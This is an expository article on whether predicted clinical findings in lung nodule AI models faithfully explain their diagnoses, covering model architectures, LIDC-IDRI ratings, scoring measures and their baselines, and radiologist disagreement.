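# Accurate explanations and faithful explanations in medical AI: what auxiliary-task accuracy shows and does not show

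## Models that predict clinical findings to explain a diagnosis

Some medical AI models output a diagnosis together with scores for the findings a doctor would look for in the same image or record. Their developers offer these scores as the explanation of the diagnosis. Much of the research concerns lung nodules, which are small lesions, typically 3 to 30 mm across, that can be harmless or an early cancer.

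A neural network might process a small block of a CT scan around a nodule and output "malignant", along with three scores from 1 to 5: 2 for margin (the border is poorly defined), 4 for spiculation (spikes radiate from the edge) and 5 for texture (the nodule is solid). If a radiologist looks at the scan and agrees with all three scores, that is evidence that they are accurate, but it does not show that the network output "malignant" because of the poorly defined border and the spikes.

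Accurate scores do not show that the network based its diagnosis on them. The network may have computed the diagnosis from the nodule's size, or from some pattern that has no clinical name, and computed the three scores without using them. Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, criticized two early lung nodule models because their developers had not shown that the scores had anything to do with the diagnosis. How the parts of the network connect determines what a reader can infer from the scores.

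### Faithful and clinically grounded explanations

A concept, also called an "attribute" or "semantic feature", is a clinically named property that developers train a model to predict, such as a nodule's margin or spiculation. Predicting concepts is an auxiliary task, which means that developers train the model to do it alongside its main task, diagnosis. The latent features lie between the image and these outputs. They are the network's internal numbers describing the input, and they have no assigned clinical meaning. A single nodule can have hundreds or thousands of them. The part of the network that outputs the concepts is the concept head, and the part that outputs the diagnosis is the diagnosis head.

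An explanation is faithful if it describes what determined the model's output. It is clinically grounded if it uses clinicians' terms and its values match the patient's image or record.

The research literature usually contrasts faithfulness with plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The paper's example is a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a finished model. Its output will sound right but may not describe how the model reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people will act on it. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter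 of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

Clinical grounding is a stricter standard than plausibility because it requires the predicted findings to be true of the patient. For example, a spiculation score of 4 may convince a hurried reader even when the nodule is smooth.

It is easy to construct a model whose explanations are grounded but not faithful. For example, a network could score every nodule's margin, spiculation and texture correctly, but output "malignant" whenever the nodule is wider than 8 mm, without using those scores.

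An explanation can also be faithful to a model's calculation but poorly grounded in the scan. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (Tushar, Adamo and Rubin, 2026) reports an example using two existing CT networks. For each network, the method predicts eight concepts from the latent features and feeds them, along with the nodule's size, into an additive model of malignancy. The model sums the inputs' contributions, so anyone can see exactly how much each one moved a given prediction. Moving predicted spiculation from a low to a high value raised the predicted risk by 0.03 on average. But on held-out nodules, predicted spiculation accounted for only 17% of the variation in radiologists' spiculation ratings with one network and 8% with the other. For calcification, sphericity and internal structure, the figure was near zero. Size alone separated malignant from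 benign nodules about as well as the full model did.

Whether an explanation is accurate or faithful does not depend on what causes the disease. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) discusses a model that grades knee arthritis partly from swelling. Swelling does not cause arthritis, but the model's grade may still depend on it, and if it does, an explanation that reports this is faithful.

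### Three ways to connect findings and diagnosis

In the notation used here, x is the input image, z the latent features, c the concepts and y the diagnosis, and a hat marks any value the model predicts. In nearly all of these models, an encoder turns the image into latent features, z = h(x), and a concept head turns those into concept values, ĉ = g(z). The models differ in what the diagnosis head f receives.

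- Parallel heads: ŷ = f(z). Both heads start from the latent features and neither feeds the other. There is no path from ĉ to ŷ.
- Hybrid model: ŷ = f(z, ĉ). There is a path from ĉ to ŷ, and a second path from z to ŷ that bypasses the concepts.
- Strict bottleneck: ŷ = f(ĉ). The only route from the image to the diagnosis runs through the concept values.

When a model predicts concepts and the diagnosis with parallel heads, overwriting a predicted concept cannot change the diagnosis, as Koh and colleagues point out. If a radiologist corrects a predicted spiculation score from 4 to 1, a diagnosis of "malignant" stays the same. Developers still have a good reason to build such models because they can be more accurate. When Koh and colleagues trained a network to identify bird species, adding the concepts as a parallel task cut its error from 17.5% to 16.2%, while their best strict bottleneck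 had an error of 19.9%. Training on concepts can evidently improve the latent features that both heads share, which helps the diagnosis, but the model still does not use the predicted concept values to make it.

The architecture of a hybrid model doesn't show how much the diagnosis depends on the predicted concepts, ĉ. The diagnosis head may rely heavily on ĉ, or it may give ĉ almost no weight and rely on the image features, z. Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification*, chose this design because a fixed list of concepts may be noisy or may miss relevant evidence in the scan. They warn against reading the concepts as a complete causal explanation of each decision.

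A strict bottleneck model computes its diagnosis only from the clinical findings, or concepts, that it predicts. The lung nodule model in *Certified, Not Explained* (Parveen and Zia, 2026) does this by calculating the probability of malignancy as a logistic function of six concept probabilities. A doctor can overwrite any of the six and see the recomputed diagnosis. Tushar and colleagues' model comes close to this design, but its diagnosis also uses nodule size alongside the concepts.

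Published models do not always fit these categories neatly, because the diagnosis head may receive more information than the scores the user sees. In HSCNN, a hybrid model from *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2018), the diagnosis head receives the shared latent features and an inner layer of each concept branch, but not the displayed scores. *Encoding Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses* (LaLonde, Torigian and Bagci, 2019) describes X-Caps as predicting malignancy solely from interpretable features. X-Caps represents each concept as a vector of 16 numbers and displays the vector's length as the score, but the diagnosis head receives the whole vector. Two nodules could therefore show identical scores and get different diagnoses. A later capsule model, Proto-Caps, stores typical examples of each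 concept and computes the diagnosis from the latent vectors of the closest ones, according to *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024).

This is why Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same testing as any other explanation.

### How developers train these models

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. For models with concepts the usual loss adds up the errors on both tasks:

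L = L_diagnosis + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λₖLₖ

Here L₁ to Lₖ are the errors on the k concepts, and each weight λ sets how much that concept counts. Shen and colleagues gave each of their five concepts its own weight. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), which describes a cancer-imaging model, uses one weight for all its concepts. The formula measures only how well each output matches its own label, so any dependence of the diagnosis on the concepts has to come from the design of the network.

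For a bottleneck, Koh and colleagues set out three training schemes:

- Independent. The concept predictor learns from images and expert annotations. The diagnosis head learns separately, from the experts' own concept values and the diagnoses. The head meets predicted concepts for the first time when the model is in use.
- Sequential. The concept predictor learns first, as above. The diagnosis head then learns from the predicted values, so it can adjust to the predictor's typical mistakes.
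- Joint. Both parts learn together by reducing the combined loss. The concept values can now drift away from the experts' values wherever that improves the diagnosis.

The weight λ controls how far the predicted concepts drift from their labels. At zero, training ignores those labels and produces an ordinary network. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the most accurate final predictions while keeping concept accuracy high, using 1 for knee X-rays and 0.01 for birds.

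On the knee X-rays, the choice of training scheme made little difference to accuracy. The typical error in the arthritis grade, on a four-level scale, was 0.435 with independent training and 0.418 with both sequential and joint training. The concept errors were also close, at 0.529 for independent, 0.527 for sequential and 0.543 for joint training.

The schemes have more effect on what a concept value means. A model may pass on its concepts as probabilities or scores (soft concepts) or as yes/no decisions (hard concepts), and a soft value can carry extra information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies, where the number labelled "tumour grade" comes to encode whether the cancer has spread. This is called leakage, meaning that a predicted concept value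 contains information beyond the concept itself, which the diagnosis head can use.

Sequential training is common in work on lung nodules. Parveen and Zia used it, as did Brocki and Chung (2023) in *Integration of Radiomics and Tumor Biomarkers in Interpretable Machine Learning Models*. Brocki and Chung passed the predicted concepts to a separate classifier, together with standard measurements of the nodule's shape and texture. They acknowledge that although a clinician can immediately understand what a predicted concept means, an opaque network still computed it.

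### The LIDC-IDRI collection

Training a concept head requires images that experts have labelled with the concepts, and few public collections include such labels. Most work on lung nodules uses LIDC-IDRI, which seven academic centres and eight medical imaging companies assembled. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (Armato, McLennan and colleagues, 2011) describes the finished database, which contains 1,018 CT cases from 1,010 patients, eight of whom have two scans.

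Four experienced chest radiologists read each scan twice. Each worked alone the first time, then saw the other three readers' anonymous marks and could revise their own. They didn't have to reach a consensus, so their disagreements remain in the data. Of the 2,669 lesions that at least one reader marked as nodules of 3 mm or more, only 928 were marked that way by all four. A nodule can therefore have from one to four sets of ratings.

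The readers rated eight characteristics of each such nodule. Six use ordered scales from 1 to 5:

- subtlety, from extremely subtle to obvious;
- sphericity, from linear to round;
- margin, from poorly defined to sharp;
- lobulation, or how far the outline bulges into lobes, from none to marked;
- spiculation, from none to marked;
- texture, from non-solid to solid.

The other two, calcification and internal structure, use categories with no natural order, such as "fluid" or "fat". In March 2010, The Cancer Imaging Archive (TCIA), which hosts the collection, corrected its documentation to say that 1 means none and 5 means marked for lobulation and spiculation. Some later papers still give both scales in reverse.

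The readers also rated how likely each nodule was to be malignant, again from 1 to 5. Most studies use the average of these ratings as the "diagnosis" because only a limited number of cases have biopsy results or other confirmation. A model trained on these labels learns to predict radiologists' suspicion of cancer, and the same radiologists also supplied the concept labels.

Researchers usually drop nodules whose average rating falls in the middle of the scale, but their rules differ. Brocki and Chung dropped those with a median of 3 and kept 854 nodules. LaLonde and colleagues required at least three readers per nodule, dropped those with a mean of 3, and kept 1,149. Scores from two papers on LIDC-IDRI may describe rather different sets of nodules.

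### Three claims behind one score

Developers usually support a concept explanation by reporting concept agreement: how closely the predicted concepts match expert annotations on cases held out from training. A reader who sees a high figure, and then sees "malignant, spiculation 4", is likely to accept three claims at once:

1. The concept values are right.
2. The network derived them from the right evidence.
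3. They determined the diagnosis.

Concept agreement is direct evidence for the claim that the values are right, to the extent that the annotations are right. The other two claims can be false even when agreement is high.

If spiculated nodules in a collection also tend to be large, a network can score well on spiculation by measuring size. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still reach high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes some experimental support for this concern. In one study, researchers masked the part of an image that contained a concept, and the models still output values for it. A strict bottleneck does not solve this problem because, as Parveen and Zia note, it shows which concept values went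 into the diagnosis but not where in the image each value came from.

Whether the predicted findings determined the diagnosis depends first on the model's design. If parallel heads predict the findings and the diagnosis, the findings cannot have determined the diagnosis, however accurate they are. In a hybrid model, they may have influenced it to an unknown degree. In a strict bottleneck, they did determine it, though because of leakage a predicted value may have carried information beyond the finding it is named for.

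Shen and colleagues show one nodule for which their hybrid model got four of the five concepts wrong but the diagnosis right, and another for which it got all five concepts right but wrongly output "malignant". Two selected cases cannot establish how much the diagnosis head relied on the concepts, and even a strict bottleneck could produce both results. Its diagnosis head could weigh correct findings badly or reach the right diagnosis from wrong findings by chance. Measuring the reliance would require changing the concept information inside the model and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

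## Scoring predicted findings against expert ratings

To measure concept agreement, developers combine the radiologists' ratings into one reference value for each nodule, run the trained model on scans from patients held out of training, and compare the predicted concept values with the reference values. A good result must beat a baseline to be evidence that the predicted values are right, because a model that gives every nodule the same rating can score very well on some common measures.

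### From several ratings to one score

Suppose four radiologists rate a nodule's spiculation 2, 4, 4 and 5. The mean is 3.75 and the median is 4, so if a developer counts 4 and above as "spiculated", the nodule is spiculated by the median but not by the mean. Shen and colleagues and LaLonde and colleagues used the mean. *Reducing Annotation Need in Self-Explanatory Models for Lung Nodule Diagnosis* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2022) used the median. *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* (Narayanan, 2026) treated each radiologist's rating as a separate example, so one nodule can appear up to four times in the test set with different labels. Radiologists often disagree about these findings, which limits how far any of these reference values can be treated as the truth.

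Developers hold out some of the data because a model can memorise its training examples. Tushar and colleagues show how large this effect can be, using R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions account for. One of their two networks describes each nodule with 4,096 numbers, but they had only 2,610 nodules. R² reached 0.98 on the nodules used for fitting, but the highest they report on held-out nodules is 0.24, for subtlety.

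The training and test sets should not share patients. Two nodules in the same patient share a scanner, a pair of lungs and a panel of readers, so training on one makes the other an easier test. Narayanan and Ali and colleagues split their data by patient. Shen and colleagues split by scan, which is nearly the same thing in LIDC-IDRI. Lu and colleagues split by nodule, so nodules from one patient could be in both sets. Many groups also use cross-validation, repeating the split so that each part of the data is the test set once.

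The last step is to compare the model's predictions with the reference ratings. In the formulas below, n is the number of test nodules, cᵢ is the reference rating of nodule i, and ĉᵢ is the model's prediction of that rating.

- Exact accuracy = (number of nodules with ĉᵢ = cᵢ) / n
- Within-one accuracy = (number of nodules with |ĉᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ 1) / n
- Mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |ĉᵢ − cᵢ|
- Balanced accuracy = the exact accuracy within each category, averaged over the categories. For a yes/no finding, this is (sensitivity + specificity) / 2. Sensitivity is the share of nodules with the finding that the model gets right, and specificity is the share of nodules without it that the model gets right.
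- AUC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋), where s₊ is the model's score for a randomly chosen nodule with the finding and s₋ its score for one without. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.
- Quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − Σ (a − b)² O(a,b) / Σ (a − b)² E(a,b). Here O(a,b) is the share of nodules with reference rating a and prediction b. E(a,b) is the share one would expect if the ratings and predictions were unrelated, which is the share of nodules with rating a times the share with prediction b. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

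### What a constant answer scores

In a hypothetical dataset, the ratings 1 to 5 for a concept make up 2%, 5%, 18%, 40% and 35% of the nodules. Model A outputs 4 for every nodule, so its output contains no information about any individual nodule. Model B outputs 3 when the reference rating is 1, 2 or 3, and 4 when it is 4 or 5, so it separates low ratings from high ones perfectly.

| Measure | Model A (always 4) | Model B (3 or 4) |
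|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 40% | 58% |
| Within-one accuracy | 93% | 98% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Balanced accuracy over five levels | 20% | 40% |
| AUC for 4–5 against 1–3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

Model A is within one point for every nodule rated 3, 4 or 5, so its within-one accuracy is 93% (18 + 40 + 35). Shuffling its predictions among the nodules would leave its average squared error unchanged at 0.91, so its kappa is 1 − 0.91/0.91 = 0. Model A is useless, but its within-one accuracy differs from Model B's by only five percentage points.

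Real ratings can be just as lopsided. *Tri-Reader* (2026), which describes software for annotating lung nodules, reports an average spiculation rating of 1.36 on a scale from 1 to 5 for the nodules that its detection models found in LNDb, another collection of chest CT scans. At most about 18% of those nodules can therefore have a rating above 3, so a model that always outputs 2 would be within one point for at least about 82% of them.

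Plain accuracy on yes/no labels has the same problem. Narayanan trained a network with parallel heads for malignancy, spiculation and lobulation, and tested the spiculation head on 584 ratings, of which 67 were positive. Specificity was 0.969 and sensitivity was 0.030, so the head found about two of the 67. Those figures imply a plain accuracy of 86%, while answering "not spiculated" every time would have scored 89%. Narayanan also reports a balanced accuracy of 0.499 and an AUC of 0.546, which show the failure more clearly because both are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The network also predicted malignancy poorly, with an AUC of 0.558.

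Kappa and balanced accuracy have weaknesses too. If nearly all the nodules have the same rating, a few errors can push kappa close to zero, so a low value may partly reflect a test set with little variation. Balanced accuracy gives a category with five nodules as much weight as one with five hundred, which makes it unstable when some categories are rare. It is safest to report several measures, along with the scores from always giving the same rating.

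### HSCNN

In 2018, Shen and colleagues published HSCNN, a hybrid model that was an early attempt to explain a lung nodule network's diagnosis in radiologists' terms. They believed it was the first network architecture to emphasise interpretability.

The network takes a 40 mm cube of the CT scan centred on the nodule. Two blocks of convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, turn the cube into shared latent features. Five branches then predict margin, texture, sphericity, subtlety and calcification. Each branch has a 256-unit layer, a 64-unit layer and a yes/no output.

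The diagnosis head receives the shared features and a hidden layer of each branch, not the branch's yes/no output. Shen and colleagues chose this to pass on information that was less specific to each concept but still useful for the diagnosis.

They trained and tested the network on 4,252 annotations from 897 scans, using nodules that at least three radiologists had marked. Each radiologist's annotation counted as a separate example, but all annotations of one nodule had the same labels. For malignancy and most concepts, they averaged the ratings and converted each average to a yes/no label using a cut-off of 4. For calcification, they took a majority vote and labelled only whether any was present.

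The study used yes/no labels because some ratings were very rare (only 11 of the 4,252 cases had the label "linear" for sphericity) and because radiologists agree more often on two levels than on five. It left out internal structure because radiologists had called nearly every nodule soft tissue, and spiculation and lobulation because TCIA had reported inconsistent annotations for an unknown subset of cases.

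Shen and colleagues divided the scans into four parts. In each of four rounds, they used two parts for training, one for choosing settings and one for testing. From each round they kept the version of the network with the lowest error on malignancy, regardless of its error on the concepts.

The same network trained without the concept branches had an AUC for malignancy of 0.847 and an accuracy of 83.4%. Adding the branches raised these to 0.856 and 84.2%. Calling every nodule benign would have given an accuracy of 75.5%. Sensitivity rose from 66.8% to 70.5%, while specificity stayed at 88.9%. A paired t-test on the four AUC differences gave p = 0.005, but that p-value is not very reliable because there were only four rounds and their training data overlapped.

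The concept results look different after accounting for how often each label occurs. In the table below, the share of the more common label comes from Shen and colleagues' label counts, and balanced accuracy is the average of their reported sensitivity and specificity.

| Concept | Accuracy | Share of commoner label | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | 90.8% | 88.3% | 85% | 0.930 |
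| Texture | 83.4% | 87.8% | 75% | 0.850 |
| Margin | 72.5% | 61.4% | 70% | 0.776 |
| Subtlety | 71.9% | 63.1% | 73% | 0.803 |
| Sphericity | 55.2% | 54.2% | 55% | 0.568 |

For texture, always answering "solid" would have been more accurate than the network. The network still learned something about texture, since its AUC of 0.850 is well above chance. Shen and colleagues gave errors on the rarer label more weight during training, which tends to find more of the rare cases but lower plain accuracy. The network's accuracy was highest for calcification, where it beat always giving the more common label by only 2.5 points, but its AUC was excellent. The network failed on sphericity, where it could barely tell rounder nodules from less round ones.

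Shen and colleagues presented individual nodules to show how a doctor might use the output. In one benign case, the network predicted no calcification, a sharp margin, a round shape, good contrast with the surrounding lung and a solid texture. All five predictions matched the labels and fit what radiologists expect of a benign nodule. In a malignant case, the network predicted that a nodule was less round, although it was labeled round. Shen and colleagues defended the prediction because the nodule looks regular in one plane but elongated in the other two. Their defense raises a fair point about the label, and it also shows how easily someone can justify a prediction after seeing it.

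Shen and colleagues' two failure cases were both benign nodules. In one, the network got the diagnosis right despite getting every concept except calcification wrong, and in the other it got the diagnosis wrong despite getting all five concepts right. In response, they consider adding more concepts, and list size, spiculation, lobulation and location as informative features that the model lacked.

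### X-Caps

LaLonde and colleagues published X-Caps, a capsule network, a year later. Each unit in an ordinary network outputs a single number, whereas a capsule outputs a vector, a list of numbers that together define a length and a direction. The length can represent how strongly a property is present, and the direction can represent its form.

X-Caps takes a flat image of the nodule as input instead of a cube. A convolutional layer and a first set of small capsules process the image and pass their results to six larger capsules, one each for subtlety, sphericity, margin, lobulation, spiculation and texture. In the original capsule network, a lower capsule divides its output among the higher ones, which makes sense for handwritten digits because a 5 cannot also be a 3. A nodule can be both lobulated and spiculated, so LaLonde and colleagues let a lower capsule contribute fully to several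 concepts.

A final layer computes the diagnosis from all 16 numbers in each of the six vectors. During training, only the vectors' lengths have to match the radiologists' average ratings, so their directions can vary with anything that helps the network's other tasks.

One of those tasks is to redraw the nodule from the capsules. LaLonde and colleagues varied individual numbers in a capsule and looked at how the redrawn nodule changed, and they argue that this gives confidence that the capsule represents its concept. The other task is diagnosis, for which X-Caps predicts the distribution of the radiologists' malignancy ratings rather than their average. The predicted distribution should therefore be broad for a nodule on which the radiologists disagreed.

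LaLonde and colleagues tested X-Caps with five-fold cross-validation and counted a prediction as correct if it was within one point of the radiologists' rating. Accuracy was 93.1% for texture, 90.4% for subtlety, 85.4% for sphericity, 84.1% for margin, 75.2% for spiculation and 70.7% for lobulation. For malignancy, it was 86.4%, compared with 77.0% for the original capsule network.

They also removed or replaced parts of the design to see what each contributed. Malignancy accuracy fell to 80.3% without the redrawing task, to 80.7% with the original routing rule, and to 83.1% when the network predicted the average rating instead of the spread. They warn that capsule networks can be fragile, and report that training often failed from some random starting points.

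### Why the two sets of scores are not comparable

HSCNN's concept scores are accuracies on yes/no labels, while the X-Caps scores count any answer within one point on a five-point scale as correct. LaLonde and colleagues nevertheless put HSCNN's scores in the same table as their own and concluded that X-Caps models the concepts far better. The X-Caps scores are higher by margins ranging from about 10 points for texture to 30 for sphericity.

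In the worked example, the scoring rule alone changes Model A's score by 18 percentage points. Model A always outputs 4, which scores 93% under the X-Caps rule and 75% when the ratings are divided into 1–3 and 4–5, as for HSCNN.

HSCNN's label counts also give a rough baseline for X-Caps. Shen and colleagues labeled texture "solid" when the average rating was high, and 87.8% of their annotations had that label. A constant answer of 4 would be within one point of all of those ratings and some of the others. X-Caps's 93.1% for texture is therefore at most about five percentage points better than a constant answer would score on Shen and colleagues' nodules. The two groups selected nodules differently, so this is only an indication, but it suggests that the most impressive number in the table may be one of the least informative.

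The malignancy scores have the same problem. LaLonde and colleagues applied the within-one rule to these as well, after dropping nodules with an average rating of 3. A model that always output 3 would be correct for every remaining nodule rated between 2 and 4, without distinguishing benign from malignant. HSCNN classified each nodule as either benign or malignant, and its test set included the ambiguous nodules, labeled benign.

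X-Caps may well predict the concepts better than HSCNN. To find out, someone would have to run both models on the same held-out patients, with the same labels and measure.

### cRedAnno

Lu and colleagues designed cRedAnno to reduce the number of expert annotations that such a model needs. They first train an image encoder, without labels, to produce matching outputs for different crops and alterations of the same image. They then freeze the encoder and train a linear predictor for each concept and another for malignancy. cRedAnno is a hybrid model because its malignancy predictor receives both the latent features and the predicted concepts.

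The study used 730 nodules, 518 for training and 212 for testing, and applied the within-one rule from X-Caps. With all the training annotations, concept scores ranged from 94.2% for lobulation to 97.4% for sphericity, and malignancy accuracy was 88.3%. With only 1% of the annotations, concept scores ranged from 89.7% to 96.5%, with sphericity falling by less than one percentage point, and malignancy accuracy was 86.1%.

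Lu and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the features from the first stage. They may be right, and the malignancy result supports them because it uses yes/no labels in a nearly even test set of 108 benign and 104 malignant nodules. But the concept scores could be high because most ratings lie close together, in which case a predictor can learn the typical rating from a handful of examples and score above 90%. A baseline that always gives the same answer would show how much of the score comes from this.

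The within-one rule makes no sense for calcification, whose six categories are numbered but have no natural order. Under the rule, a model is correct if it outputs "central calcification" (5) for a nodule with no calcification (6).

The cRedAnno results table repeats the HSCNN figures beside those of X-Caps and cRedAnno, again without separating yes/no accuracy from within-one accuracy. It also includes an earlier model trained with concept labels for only a sixth of its examples. That model scored 82.4% on malignancy but between 39% and 64% on the concepts. Lu and colleagues consider those concept scores no better than guessing and call this result the opposite of trustworthiness.

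### Results from 2025 and 2026

Gallée, Beer and Götz (2025) still used within-one accuracy in *Hierarchical Vision Transformer with Prototypes for Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, where they tested HierViT, a model that computes the diagnosis from the internal vectors of its concept branches. Its within-one accuracy on LIDC-IDRI ranged from 90.8% for spiculation to 99.8% for internal structure, and was 94.8% for malignancy. They also trained a concept bottleneck model on this collection, which is better than copying a figure from another paper. That model scored between 89.0% and 99.0% on the concepts and 91.6% on malignancy. They took the X-Caps figures from its publication, and they did not include a baseline that always gives the same answer.

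The interval reported for HierViT's malignancy score, 94.5% to 95.1%, is also too narrow because it treats 27,379 images as independent, though many of them show the same nodule. The standard deviation across the five rounds of cross-validation was 1.4 points. Narayanan's method of repeatedly resampling whole patients is more realistic. On that study's 112 test patients, it gave a 95% interval from −0.087 to 0.090 for the difference in AUC between a model with concept heads and one without.

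HierViT's scores on skin lesions are much lower. On a dermatology collection with seven concepts, each with two or three categories, its exact accuracy ranged from 59.2% to 87.6%. Skin lesions may be harder, but at least part of the difference must come from the stricter measure.

A high score can mean little when a concept barely varies. In *Minimum Data, Maximum Impact*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2025) trained HierViT with concept labels for 20 images and then for 19,713. The average concept score rose from 80.1% to 95.0%, but the score for internal structure was 99.8% both times. Nearly every nodule is soft tissue, so the model had almost nothing to learn about this concept.

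Ali and colleagues reported several measures, which makes their results easier to judge. Sphericity had the highest within-one accuracy of their six ordered concepts, 93.67%, and the lowest kappa, 0.191. Calcification had an accuracy of 89.87%, but a balanced accuracy of 44.93% and an unweighted kappa of 0.713, so the model had probably learned to recognise the common categories and failed on the rare ones. Accuracy for internal structure was 100%, but Ali and colleagues point out that every test nodule belonged to the same category.

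Sphericity is a useful test case because many groups have tried to predict it. Within-one accuracy was 85.4% for X-Caps and 97.4% for both cRedAnno and HierViT. Results are poor on measures that give no credit for always predicting the same rating: an AUC of 0.568 for HSCNN, a kappa of 0.191 for Ali and colleagues' model, and an R² near zero for both of Tushar and colleagues' networks. Predicting the average rating for every nodule would give an R² of zero. cRedAnno and HierViT may be better at judging sphericity than these other models, but their within-one scores are not good evidence of it.

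The choice of measure matters just as much in other collections. In *FZ-VLM*, Dutta, Manokaran and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about nodules from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study. Of the three findings with categories, attenuation (how dense the nodule looks) had the highest accuracy, 79.1%, but the lowest average sensitivity across its categories, 0.52. For diameter, the model was exactly right 21.4% of the time and within 5 mm 87.9% of the time. In another sample from the same trial, which Tushar and colleagues used, half the nodules measured 6 mm or less, so a 5 mm tolerance is very generous.

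Dutta and colleagues also tried the model on 16 veterinary CT images, where it scored 87.5% for both margin and attenuation. They caution that most of those nodules had smooth margins and soft-tissue density, which may have inflated the scores.

A model can diagnose accurately even when the concept values presented as explanations are mostly wrong. In their 20-image experiment, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues also trained a strict bottleneck with eight concepts. With so few concept labels, its concept values were within one point of the radiologists' ratings only 19.1% of the time on average, yet its malignancy score was 91.4%. With all the concept labels, its concept values were within one point about 94% of the time, and its malignancy score was almost the same, at 91.6%.

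## How far expert ratings can serve as ground truth

Concept scores are calculated as if the radiologists' ratings were correct. If two radiologists rate the same nodule's spiculation 2 and 4, no model can match both. If a dataset contains faulty ratings, a model can raise its score by reproducing the errors.

### How often readers agree

*Measuring Interobserver Disagreement in Rating Diagnostic Characteristics of Pulmonary Nodule* compares the radiologists' ratings of 1,880 LIDC-IDRI nodules. Its disagreement index is based on the average difference between ratings of the same nodule, where 0 means identical ratings. The table below lists the index alongside the share of the most common rating, calculated from the counts of 3,091 labels per characteristic in *Semantic characteristic grading of pulmonary nodules based on deep neural networks*.

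| Characteristic | Disagreement index | Share of commonest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Subtlety | 0.234 | 49% |
| Margin | 0.223 | 43% |
| Sphericity | 0.217 | 32% |
| Malignancy | 0.214 | 29% |
| Lobulation | 0.194 | 45% |
| Spiculation | 0.162 | 54% |
| Texture | 0.135 | 81% |
| Calcification | 0.039 | 93% |
| Internal structure | 0.005 | 99.5% |

Disagreement is lowest where one rating dominates. All but 16 of the 3,091 labels for internal structure are "soft tissue", so two radiologists would nearly always agree even without looking at the scan. The index does not correct for such chance agreement. By these counts, a model that always answered 2 for spiculation would have a within-one accuracy of 84%, which is higher than X-Caps scored on its own selection of nodules.

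Reducing the five levels to two can raise or lower the index, depending on where the split falls. In the same study, the index was 0.277 when a margin rating of 3 was grouped with "poorly defined" and 0.169 when it was grouped with "sharp". HSCNN's labels used the first grouping, applied to averaged ratings.

Agreement also varies a lot between studies of similar findings. In *Visual discrimination of screen-detected persistent from transient subsolid nodules*, which covers nodules that are at least partly hazy, pairs of readers agreed on the margin 64% of the time and on the subtype of a well-defined margin only 47% of the time. In *Density homogeneity as a crucial CT indicator*, three radiologists agreed much better on solid nodules under 1 cm, with a kappa of 0.77 for lobulation and at least 0.80 for shape, margin and spiculation. Agreement on a concept therefore depends on the nodules,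 the categories available and probably how closely the readers have worked together.

Expert agreement on chest X-rays spans a similar range. *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset of clinicians' reasoning about them, reports kappas of 0.78 for support devices such as tubes, 0.71 for oedema (fluid in the lungs), 0.60 for lung lesions, 0.44 for lung opacity and 0.30 for pneumonia. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, agreement on oedema between individual radiologists was only 0.23 by Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That study attributes the disagreement on oedema mainly to readers using different thresholds, and disagreement on fractures mainly to readers missing subtle ones.

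### The highest score a model can earn

A simple calculation shows how disagreement limits a concept score. Let r be one radiologist's rating of a nodule, and write r = t + e. Here t is the average rating that a very large panel would give the nodule, and e is this radiologist's departure from that average. The reliability ρ is the share of the variation in r that comes from t:

ρ = Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(e))

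If radiologists depart from the average independently, ρ is also the correlation between two radiologists' ratings. The scan contains nothing that predicts e, so even a perfect model has an expected R² of at most ρ against one radiologist. Averaging m radiologists divides Var(e) by m, which raises the limit:

R²max = mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.4, the limit on R² is 0.40 against one radiologist and 0.73 against the average of four. Tushar and colleagues' best R² for spiculation, 0.17, would be poor if the limit were 0.73 but fairly respectable if it were 0.25. Few papers on lung nodules report enough for readers to work out which limit applies.

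The independence assumption is doubtful for LIDC-IDRI, because each radiologist saw the others' marks before finalising their own. Errors that radiologists share raise their agreement without making the ratings more accurate. Researchers also cannot easily correct for individual habits, because they cannot follow one radiologist through the collection. The Cancer Imaging Archive warns that the first radiologist listed for one scan is not necessarily the first listed for another.

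Panels of experts agree with each other more than individual experts do, but still not fully. In the X-ray study, two panels of three radiologists each read 1,100 images. Agreement on nodules rose from 0.18 between individuals to 0.37 between the panels' majority votes, and on fractures from 0.51 to 0.64. When each panel instead discussed its differences and reached a consensus, agreement between the panels was 0.74 on fractures but 0.33 on nodules, slightly below the 0.37 from majority voting.

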